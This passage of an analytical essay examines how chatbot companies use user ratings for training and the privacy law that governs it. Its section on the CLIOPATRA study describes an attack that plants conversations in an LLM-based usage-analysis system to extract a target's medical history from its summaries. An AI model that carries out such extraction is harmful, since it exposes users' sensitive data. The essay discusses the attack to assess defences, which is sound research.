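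*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, is the broadest comparison, covering these four companies plus Amazon and Microsoft. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy from May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find notices that the policies didn't link to. They then coded 28 documents by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. For Amazon, the evidence of training was a notice in the chatbot's window, because the written policies didn't mention AI training.

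A study of this kind shows what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do. The terms are also hard to find, and OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents. King and colleagues found explicit statements about training on user feedback only at Anthropic and Google. They recorded OpenAI's position as unspecified, although OpenAI now states its rule plainly on a help page.

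Anthropic was the last of the six to train by default. Until autumn 2025 it used consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes the new terms, under which Anthropic may train on chats unless the user disables a setting. Anthropic says it uses chats if "you choose to allow us", but someone who never changes the setting now contributes. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user declines. It keeps feedback for five years in either case, and it announced no change to that period when it revised the policy in January and July 2026.

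Users who opt out of letting Google train on their Gemini chats lose some features. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, describes a setting called Keep activity. While it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and trains on them. Turning it off stops training on future chats, but those chats no longer appear in the user's history, and Gemini loses its connection to some other services, including Google Workspace. Google still holds each chat for 72 hours. Regardless of the settings, Google also processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services, so even users who opt out depend on how well Google anonymises their chats.

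Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources. PolitiFact reports that users can't switch off Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and that people in the United States have no standard legal right to opt out of AI training. Meta does let people in the EU opt out, according to BGR, so it can offer an opt-out when it has to. In August 2026, Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that Meta had begun to introduce an incognito mode that stores no conversation data.

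OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers better terms than consumers and don't train on businesses' conversations by default. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system. But as with consumers, Anthropic makes an exception for ratings. If an employee rates a response, Anthropic may train on that conversation. The owner of the organisation's account can disable ratings for all its members, whereas nobody can make that decision for consumers as a group.

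### What one click sends

Companies differ in how much text they collect with a rating. OpenAI and Anthropic collect the conversation in which the user clicked. If Keep activity is off, Google collects the feedback plus context that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, with any files or data from connected apps that those chats contain. Someone who asks Gemini about a lump in the morning and complains about a recipe in the evening may then send both chats to reviewers. Anthropic doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations, and it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat.

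Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, examined this override in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), which compares the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He collected the material between 1 and 23 February 2026 and left out Meta AI because it is embedded in social apps with their own data flows. He found that at least two providers other than Google let one click silently override an opt-out for a whole conversation. Google's October wording brings the total to at least three. Claude users see a feedback form when they click, so Anthropic has an obvious place to put a warning.

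Christakis recommends making opt-outs "feedback-proof", so that rating an answer can't cancel them. A company could reasonably reply that a user who reports a bad answer wants somebody to look at it, and that the company can learn almost nothing from a thumbs-down without the conversation. That justifies reading the conversation to find the fault, but it doesn't obviously justify training on it or keeping it for five years. When a user submits a rating, the company could ask whether it may also train on the conversation.

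Without such a question, a click is weak evidence of what the user wants. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 US survey in which fewer than 29% of adults accepted the use of health information from chatbots for training. Reactions that don't look like reports are even weaker evidence. The hearts Meta used to build its reward model came from people reacting to a message much as they would to a friend's. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy counts feedback to the AI among the interactions the company collects.

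### What the companies remove

All four companies say they remove some information from the data, but their descriptions are too vague to check. OpenAI takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training sets. Anthropic uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data. Microsoft was the most specific of the companies in the Stanford study, listing names, phone numbers, device identifiers and addresses among the data it says it removes. None of the companies gives an error rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the filters miss one phone number in ten or one in a million.

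Even a perfect filter for names and numbers would leave the story the user told. King and colleagues describe reporters' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but still warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. With this warning, Google candidly admits that disconnecting the account may not be enough.

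Removing the link between conversations and accounts can make stronger protection harder. To guarantee a privacy budget for everything a user ever sent, a company must know which conversations came from that user so it can limit their combined influence on the model. If it removes the link before training, it can still protect each conversation separately, but a user who rates 50 answers has 50 separate exposures. To provide a per-user guarantee, the company would have to apply the limit before removing the identifiers.

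Google publishes an exact rule for location data. Before it stores a user's location with a chat, it coarsens the location to an area larger than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users. Because the rule is public, anyone can argue that 1,000 is too few. Google publishes no comparable figure for the text of the conversation, which usually reveals far more.

### A switch instead of a budget

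In differential privacy terms, a conversation that never enters training is protected at ε = 0, because the model would be the same without it, while ordinary training puts no guaranteed limit on ε. The privacy settings therefore offer only these two extremes. A user who would gladly contribute ratings at ε = 1, but not without a limit, can't choose that, and the company loses the data of everyone who cares enough to opt out.

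Christakis calls the existing protections "promise-based" in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his summary for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They depend on policy language that a company can revise, as Anthropic did in 2025. His main proposal is a Sealed Mode for sensitive subjects, beginning with health. The company would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases that it could later audit. He considers this technically feasible because Apple and Meta already run services designed so that the company can't read users' requests.

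Sealed Mode would put the strongest protection where exposure does the most harm. But users would also have to turn it on, and it would reduce accuracy by an amount Christakis doesn't measure. If most people with medical questions used it, the company would learn little about which medical answers help and which mislead. Training on sealed ratings under a small privacy budget might help, though the noise would reduce accuracy most for rare conditions.

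### A privacy standard without a budget

Anthropic has described its privacy standard in much more detail for Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool that analyzes conversations to study how people use its chatbot. The tool doesn't train models, and the standard doesn't cover the company's general handling of user data, so the standard offers no assurance about models trained on ratings. But it shows how a company sets a limit on disclosure when it has no ε to choose.

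Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a researcher writing questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one. The system groups similar answers into clusters, drops any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, and has Claude write a short description of each remaining cluster. The researcher sees only the descriptions and counts, not the conversations.

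In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot that opened the tool to research groups at Stanford and Oxford and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each partner received results from about 250,000 consumer conversations held in April and May. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations. This is hard to learn from public datasets because they lean towards casual use. Anthropic limited its contractual right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The partners could otherwise publish whatever they found.

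Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the design of each study, and its staff read every cluster before release. The Societal Impacts team, which was also running the pilot, made the final decision on what to share. Anthropic gave it that authority to support the programme's goal of independent research. The Census Bureau's committee was also internal, but its purpose was not to get one project published. A team whose success depends on releasing data has a reason to judge the privacy risk acceptable, even if it is conscientious. The Societal Impacts team removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including some that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

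The minimum cluster size is somewhat like ε in differential privacy, because setting it means choosing between privacy and accuracy. A higher minimum hides individuals better but leaves out more of the rare uses. Anthropic did not say what minimum it used in the pilot. It plans to raise the minimum "substantially" in future studies, but has not explained how it will choose the new one.

### The threat model and the audit

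Anthropic wrote a threat model, a document that specifies which attackers and harms a system must withstand. The company wants the published data to pass three tests of anonymity from draft European guidelines: nobody can single out a person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. The attacker is a competent outsider who uses any public source and the most capable AI models available. The attacker succeeds if he links an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learns a sensitive fact about them, exposes the members of a small group, or reveals an organisation's private plans.

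The standard depends on how sensitive the topic is. In Anthropic's example, narrowing a cluster to 20 real people is of little concern if the topic is swimming but much more serious if it is ending a relationship. This is a sensible way to account for sensitivity, which a single ε for a whole dataset ignores. But it leaves the decision to whoever judges the sensitivity in each case, and two careful reviewers could disagree without either breaking a rule.

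Anthropic also knowingly accepts that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed figure by subtraction. For example, if a cluster has 100 conversations and the published figures put 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium, a reader can tell that exactly one user was highly frustrated. The 2010 census tables revealed information in the same way. Anthropic doesn't count this as a harm unless it leads to one of the four disclosures. It also doesn't expect attackers to gain much by combining studies, since each study draws a fresh random sample. Under differential privacy, composition would quantify how much privacy loss each additional study adds.

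To test the release, Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London the threat model, the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more credits available if needed. According to the Anthropic appendix, the group couldn't reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model. The group did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept distinctive wording from the software. This finding prompted the plan to raise the minimum cluster size.

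The audit is good evidence that a capable stranger can't easily find a person in these summaries. It is weaker evidence than the Census Bureau's test of its own 2010 tables, because the Bureau's researchers could check their results against the confidential file, while the Imperial group had only the published clusters. The group also tested the release against harms and attackers that Anthropic had chosen.

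### The attack that Anthropic considers impractical

Anthropic's threat model includes an attacker who plants conversations so that the summaries reveal something about another user. Anthropic thinks this is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researcher was asking. Each study draws a random sample from an enormous number of conversations, so it would probably include few of the attacker's. Those would still have to form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human checks.

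*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed what such an attacker could do if he overcame those obstacles. The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They targeted invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible illnesses, and could add conversations to the data. In up to 65% of cases, he correctly extracted the target's medical history from the summaries, with almost no false identifications. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. A version of the attack designed to escape notice was just as precise, as was the attack on a larger dataset of 100,000 conversations, although fewer targets were vulnerable.

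Annamalai and colleagues had reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible, and described protections it was exploring. After the pilot, Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not tested this kind of attacker. Researchers in the programme, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and then attack the published summaries. To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic says its staff review each design closely and run it on WildChat first. That would probably catch a suspicious question, but it wouldn't catch an ordinary question accompanied by conversations that someone else had planted.

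Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence, but the 65% figure doesn't account for it, because the experiment analysed every target conversation. If a study samples one conversation in 400, a user who mentioned an illness to Claude once has a 0.25% chance of being in the data, however many conversations the attacker planted. Someone who discussed it in 40 separate conversations has a chance of about 10%, and further studies would raise it. The pilot probably carried very little risk from this attack for most individuals, but that estimate depends on the sampling rate and on how little the attacker knows, and both could change as the programme grows.

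A formal guarantee such as differential privacy would make the dispute over practicality much less important, because it would protect a user's conversation even if an attacker had written every other one in the dataset. Annamalai and colleagues name URANIA, a system that analyses chatbot use with formal privacy guarantees. The operator of such a system must still choose a privacy budget and a unit of privacy.

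One of the three authors works at Google, which competes with Anthropic. They say they chose Clio because it was the only system of its kind with strong privacy claims and enough documentation to reproduce. Other companies also analyse their users' chats with layered filters and no formal privacy guarantee, but they have published too little for anyone to run the same test. A company that explains its privacy methods is therefore open to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid.

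## What the law requires and what it leaves open

European and US privacy laws don't set a value of ε for training on rated conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the main US rules instead use words such as "necessary", "reasonable" and "very small". The company usually decides first what those words require, and a regulator or court may later disagree. Some of the rules can make the training unlawful whatever the value of ε.

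| Rule | What it demands of a rated conversation | Who judges | Numbers in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: legal basis | A lawful ground for training on it | The company, then a data protection authority or court | None |
| GDPR: sensitive data | An exemption, such as explicit consent | The same | None |
| GDPR: minimisation and design | No more data, and no weaker protection, than the purpose justifies | The same | None |
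| GDPR: impact assessment | A written account of the risks, with users' views "where appropriate" | The company; the authority if high risk remains | Eight weeks for the authority to reply, plus six in complex cases |
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | No deception and no unfair injury | The Commission, then the courts | None |
| California: privacy law | Proportionate use, and a risk assessment if the data are sensitive | The company, then state regulators | None for acceptable risk |
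| US: children's data | A parent's consent | The Commission | Applies under age 13 |
| US: health-privacy rule | A "very small" risk of identification before the data count as deidentified | An expert whom the data holder chooses | None on this route |

### Why the company decides first

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is the company that runs it. When a business buys a chatbot for its staff, the business is normally the controller and the chatbot company is a processor, which may handle the chats only on the business's instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Training its own models on an employee's thumbs-down is such a purpose, so the chatbot company can't pass the responsibility back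 to its customer.

The privacy budget, ε, is part of how a company processes the data, so the GDPR leaves the first decision on it to the company, which profits from accuracy. Article 5(2) requires the company to prove its compliance, and it will have trouble doing that if it can't explain its choice of ε.

### Legal basis and the balancing test

Article 6 lists six grounds for processing personal data. Two are realistic for feedback: the user's consent, and a legitimate interest of the company that the user's interests don't override. AI providers often rely on legitimate interest, although its use for training has been legally contested (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

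In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training if the company takes three steps. The company must first state a lawful and specific interest, such as improving the chatbot's answers. It must then show that the training is necessary for that interest. Finally, it must weigh the interest against the effect on the people in the data, considering how sensitive the data are, what those people could reasonably expect, and which safeguards the company has added.

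The necessity step comes closest to limiting ε. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that processing isn't necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model predicts users' ratings correctly 71% of the time without noise, 71% at ε = 4 and 66% at ε = 1. Training without noise would then be hard to defend, because ε = 4 is more private and just as accurate. The company could still argue that private training needs much more computing power, since the test allows for what is reasonable. Necessity can't settle the choice between ε = 4 and ε = 1, because ε = 1 makes the model less accurate, so that choice falls to the balancing step. A smaller ε counts in the company's favour there, but neither the GDPR nor the EDPB specifies how much weight to give five points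 of accuracy.

A company can pass the balancing test without differential privacy. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis and gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included removing some identifiers and letting users object. The court did not require a formal limit on what the model could reveal. Public posts are an easier case than chats, though, because their authors had already published them.

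A user can object to processing based on legitimate interest under Article 21, for reasons relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override hers. Companies' own opt-outs are simpler because the user needs no reason. The EDPB's opinion describes an unconditional opt-out before training as a safeguard that helps the company in the balancing test.

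Objecting after training is much less useful than objecting before it. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on the proposed reform from ztfr.eu, calls the right to object largely theoretical at that stage, since there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a model. Removing the link between a rating and an account, as Anthropic and Google do, adds another obstacle, because under Article 11 of the GDPR a company that can no longer tell which conversation was a particular user's doesn't have to keep or collect extra data to find it. Differential privacy can't restore the right to object, but a small ε per user would leave less of each person's contribution in the model to remove.

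### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exemption applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exemptions. For private chats, the realistic exemption is explicit consent, which means the user must clearly agree to the specific use.

A company can't easily confine this duty to the sensitive conversations. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the court held that a dataset collected as a whole counts as sensitive if it contains even one sensitive item and the company can't separate the items when it collects them. A chatbot company could use a classifier to remove rated conversations about health, but the classifier would miss some, and the company would lose its medical feedback.

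The Cologne court was more lenient about sensitive details that Meta collected without looking for them. It thought the prohibition covered information about third parties in other people's posts only once the person concerned asked for removal. That was a preliminary ruling about public posts, so a company that trains on private medical questions would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

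### Minimisation, design and the impact assessment

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. For a rated conversation, the company must decide whether it needs the whole conversation or only the last exchange, and whether it needs to keep the data for five years. A privacy budget doesn't determine how much data to collect or how long to keep it. A model trained at ε = 0.5 reveals little about any one user, but the company still holds the raw conversations, which its staff can read and attackers can steal.

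Article 25 bears more directly on the tradeoff. It requires data protection by design, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, and the likelihood and severity of the risks. Cost is therefore a legitimate consideration, but not a decisive one. Because the state of the art changes, a company that could reasonably say in 2022 that private training ruined its models would have to check again in 2026. The article doesn't mention differential privacy or require any particular technique.

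Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. This specifically includes large-scale use of sensitive data, so a company that trains a popular chatbot on its users' conversations almost certainly needs one. The company must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to users, and explain how it will address them. If the company trains with differential privacy, ε, δ and the unit of privacy belong in that last part.

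Article 35(9) requires the company to seek, "where appropriate", the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, without prejudice to commercial interests or security. This is the only European rule discussed here that tells a company to ask its users for more than a yes or no. The duty is weak because the company need not follow their views. In 2017 guidelines that the EDPB later endorsed, the EU's data protection authorities added that a company should record its reasons if it goes against those views or does not seek them. They accepted the confidentiality of business plans as a possible reason for not asking. That reason would rarely apply to feedback data, because a company can ask people how much risk they would accept without revealing anything about its next model.

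People outside the company may never see the assessment. The GDPR doesn't require publication, and under Article 36 the company must consult its data protection authority only if it concludes in the assessment that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. A company that rates the remaining risk as moderate can therefore decide ε on its own. Failing to carry out an assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for training without a legal basis is twice as much.

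### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers only personal data. If a model trained on rated conversations is anonymous, the company can keep, sell or publish it without applying the regulation to the model. Differential privacy could bring a company its greatest legal benefit by helping to make the model anonymous.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that models are not always anonymous, even though they store parameters instead of text. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should decide case by case, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB listed evidence that a company could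 offer, including careful selection of the training data, tests against known attacks, and privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, but it didn't say how small ε would have to be.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), issued in draft in July 2026, are open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace a 2014 opinion. The draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. A company that keeps the rated conversations may therefore have to treat data as personal even if a customer who receives the same data does not have to.

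The EDPB proposes three criteria, which Anthropic already uses in its threat model. Data that meet all of them are safely anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is specific to one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and doesn't simply follow from general knowledge.

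A stored conversation that mentions someone's illness, job and home town will often fail the first criterion. The third criterion matters most for a trained model, because a model contains no separate records to isolate. The draft notes that someone can prompt a model with what they already know about a person to get new information about them.

The draft suggests a test for whether a conclusion comes from a person's own data, and the test closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. A footnote describes a dataset D that includes a man named John Smith and a copy D′ without him. The company runs the same process on both. If an inference about Smith works the same way on either result, it comes from data about people like him and not from his own. In the draft's simpler example, anyone who knows green is a popular colour can guess that Connor likes green, but this doesn't turn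 the statement about green into personal data about Connor.

A company could therefore offer a differential privacy guarantee as evidence that a model passes this test, but the draft doesn't specify how strong the guarantee must be. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the draft doesn't explain when to use differential privacy or any of the alternatives. The 2014 opinion did assess the technique and concluded that it may remove the risks of singling out, linkage and inference, but the opinion didn't set a privacy budget either.

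The draft comes closest to a threshold in another footnote, where the EDPB says that an inference relates to a person if it produces a "significantly different" belief about them that somebody could act on. A privacy budget can be converted directly into a limit on how much a belief changes. Suppose an insurer thinks it equally likely that a customer's conversation was or wasn't in a set of chats about multiple sclerosis. With δ = 0, examining a model trained on those chats could raise that belief from 50% to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An authority would probably consider the first change insignificant. It would find that much harder to say of the second, and at ε = 8 the guarantee would barely help the company. The EDPB could set a threshold between these figures in the final guidelines, but it would then have to justify using the same number for swimming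 clubs and cancer wards.

The draft also indicates what kind of guarantee a company needs. The comparison removes *all* the data relating to Smith, so a budget for each conversation doesn't match it. A budget for everything one user ever sent comes closer, but Smith's wife may have asked the chatbot about his illness from her own account. The EDPB also requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, and an attack counts as successful if it identifies just one of them with enough confidence. A company that reports only an average leak rate therefore hasn't shown that it meets this requirement, whereas differential privacy covers every user, including the most exposed.

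The draft is less demanding than differential privacy, which assumes a worst-case attacker. It considers only means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A company could therefore train at ε = 8 and still argue from thorough attack tests that its model is anonymous. But the draft warns against assuming that attackers lack a motive, treats contractual bans on reidentification as only a supporting measure, and predicts that AI agents will make attacks faster and cheaper. It also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, since anonymous data can become personal again. A formal guarantee of differential privacy lasts better because later attacks can't weaken it.

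Training on personal data must be lawful even if the finished model is anonymous. The EDPB states that anonymising personal data is itself processing, which needs a legal basis and, for sensitive data, an exemption. DP-SGD processes raw conversations before it adds noise, so a company with no right to train on a conversation doesn't gain that right by training at ε = 0.1. Under Opinion 28/2024, the later use of a truly anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR even if the training was unlawful, but authorities can still penalise the company for the training. They can also order it to delete the dataset or the model if milder measures can't undo the harm.

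### The proposed change to the GDPR

The legal basis for training may soon become easier to establish. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would have stated explicitly that developing and operating AI can rest on legitimate interest, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would have allowed sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training.

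The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. Agence Europe (2026) reports that they favoured the article on AI training if it came with safeguards. Their strongest objections were to two neighbouring parts of the package. One was a narrower definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they resisted this because of its implications for pseudonymised data (data without names that somebody could still link back to a person). The other was Article 41a, which would have moved some authority over the meaning of personal data away from the EDPB. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the member states for following the two regulators' advice to delete it. The dispute resembles the one over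 the Census Bureau's method, because whoever decides when data stop being personal also decides much of what companies may do with them.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected Article 88c in April. The article was still missing in June, when Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that little real simplification remained for AI. The Council reversed itself in the position it agreed on 21 October, which contains a new Article 88bis. Under that article, companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest without asking for consent.

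noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen reads the text differently: because the article refers to the existing ground in Article 6, the balancing test comes with it. His reading seems more natural, though an explicit reference to AI would probably make authorities and courts readier to find in a company's favour. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. The Council's text refers to the ordinary right to object, which depends on the user's situation, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one. It does extend that right to AI processing on any legal basis, which is wider than the current law.

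For sensitive data, the Council would allow only incidental remnants in the training material. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching third parties. A small ε would be good evidence that the company had prevented disclosure through outputs, but there is no threshold for ε in the Council's text or the rest of the GDPR.

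None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members. A company that sets a budget in December 2026 should apply the GDPR as it stands.

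### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap with section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

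Under the unfairness test, the FTC could weigh the harm from a leak against the improvement in the model, which is the same kind of weighing that setting a privacy budget involves. In practice, the FTC has relied more on deception, which is easier to prove. A company that promises nothing about privacy is therefore less exposed than one that breaks a promise. Publishing an ε is a promise about privacy, so if a company advertised differential privacy at ε = 1 per user but applied it per conversation, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

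A company also can't easily escape an old privacy promise by rewriting it. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The same reasoning should apply to a privacy budget. A company that collected ratings under a published ε of 1 would need to tell users clearly, and probably get their agreement, before retraining on those ratings at ε = 8.

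The FTC's most serious penalty for AI developers is an order to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on children's data from its Kurbo app.

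These orders were based on how the companies had obtained or kept the data, and the FTC didn't have to show that any model had leaked it. A small ε would therefore be a poor defence. If a company trains its main chatbot on ratings from users it has misled, those ratings could put the whole model at risk, however little each one contributed. A careful company would not train on feedback it may have obtained or kept improperly, because removing it later could mean retraining the model.

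### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal information. It also requires a company's use of that information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another purpose that fits what consumers would expect. The Act's right to opt out covers the sale of personal information and its sharing for targeted advertising, but not a company's use of chats to train its own models. Most of the opt-outs that chatbot companies offer Californians therefore go beyond this right.

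The act doesn't cover information that a company has properly deidentified, meaning that nobody could reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to reidentify anyone, and bind recipients to the same terms by contract. California therefore relies more on promises than the EDPB does. Its wording on inference is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for conclusions drawn from the population at large. Read literally, it would cover the guess that Connor likes green, which differential privacy doesn't prevent, though a court seems unlikely to require companies to prevent such guesses.

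Deleting a user's conversation may not be enough if a model has memorised it. A 2024 amendment confirmed that personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it, but left open how a company should apply a deletion request to a trained model. A company that trained its model with a small privacy budget per user could argue that the model can't reproduce the user's data. Making that argument would be cheaper than retraining.

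Since January 2026, California's regulations have also required a risk assessment for certain activities, including processing sensitive information such as health data. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits to the consumer, the business and the public. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. The regulations list differential privacy among the safeguards a business may consider, but they don't set a value for ε. They allow companies to consult consumers but don't require it, which makes them weaker on this point than Article 35(9) of the GDPR. They provide stronger oversight, because companies must report to the state's privacy agency that they have done the assessments, and the agency or the attorney general can demand the full text.

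### Children's data and health records

Children are the main group whose data companies need permission to collect under US law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service to obtain a parent's verifiable consent if it is directed at children under 13 or actually knows that a user is under 13. When the FTC revised its rule in 2025, it stated that disclosing a child's information to others for AI training isn't integral to a service and needs separate parental consent. The revised rule also forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. In 2023, Amazon paid $25 million to settle charges that it kept children's voice recordings for years, a practice it had justified partly as a way to improve its speech recognition.

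A general chatbot that bars young children may still receive their ratings. If a reviewer reads "I'm 11" in a rated conversation, the company may have actual knowledge of the user's age, and it would be safest to delete the conversation. The law requires a parent's consent before the company collects the data, and adding noise to the data can't replace that consent.

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the most useful American precedent for choosing ε, though it doesn't cover most chatbots. It binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the firms that process data for them, and gives them two ways to deidentify records. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, as long as they don't know that the rest could identify someone. Or they can have a statistical expert determine that the risk is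 "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results that justify the conclusion.

The second route delegates judgement to a specialist, who applies the law's verbal standard to a particular dataset and recipient. In its 2012 guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services declined to give a universal figure for "very small" and noted that experts sometimes certify data for a limited time because technology changes. An expert could likewise certify a feedback dataset at ε = 2 per user for one model and one year.

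Three problems would remain. The data holder chooses and pays the expert, and no authority has to approve the result. The standard covers only identification, though a leaked vote can also reveal an opinion about someone whose identity the attacker already knows. And the rule doesn't specify how much accuracy a hospital may give up or must keep. If the specialists whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed disagree about what privacy budget is normal, two honest experts could certify very different ones, so the rule works best when somebody else has already decided how much risk is acceptable.

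### One click under both systems

Suppose Lena has turned off training in her chatbot's settings. She asks it about a new drug for her multiple sclerosis, mentions her age and the clinic she attends, and gets an answer with the wrong dose. She clicks thumbs down. The company states on its help page that rating an answer allows it to train on the whole conversation, but this doesn't appear on her screen. The company plans to train its next model on the conversation using differential privacy, with ε = 1 per user.

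If Lena lives in Lyon, the company is the controller under the GDPR and needs a legal basis for each purpose. It can probably rely on legitimate interest to have someone review the answer, because a person who reports a fault expects that. It would still need an exemption under Article 9 to read what she wrote about her health, and the safest course is to ask for her explicit consent when she sends the report. Training is a separate purpose. She has already refused it, so she has no reason to expect it, and the balancing test would probably go against the company. Her refusal may also count as an objection under Article 21, and the company would then need compelling grounds to continue.

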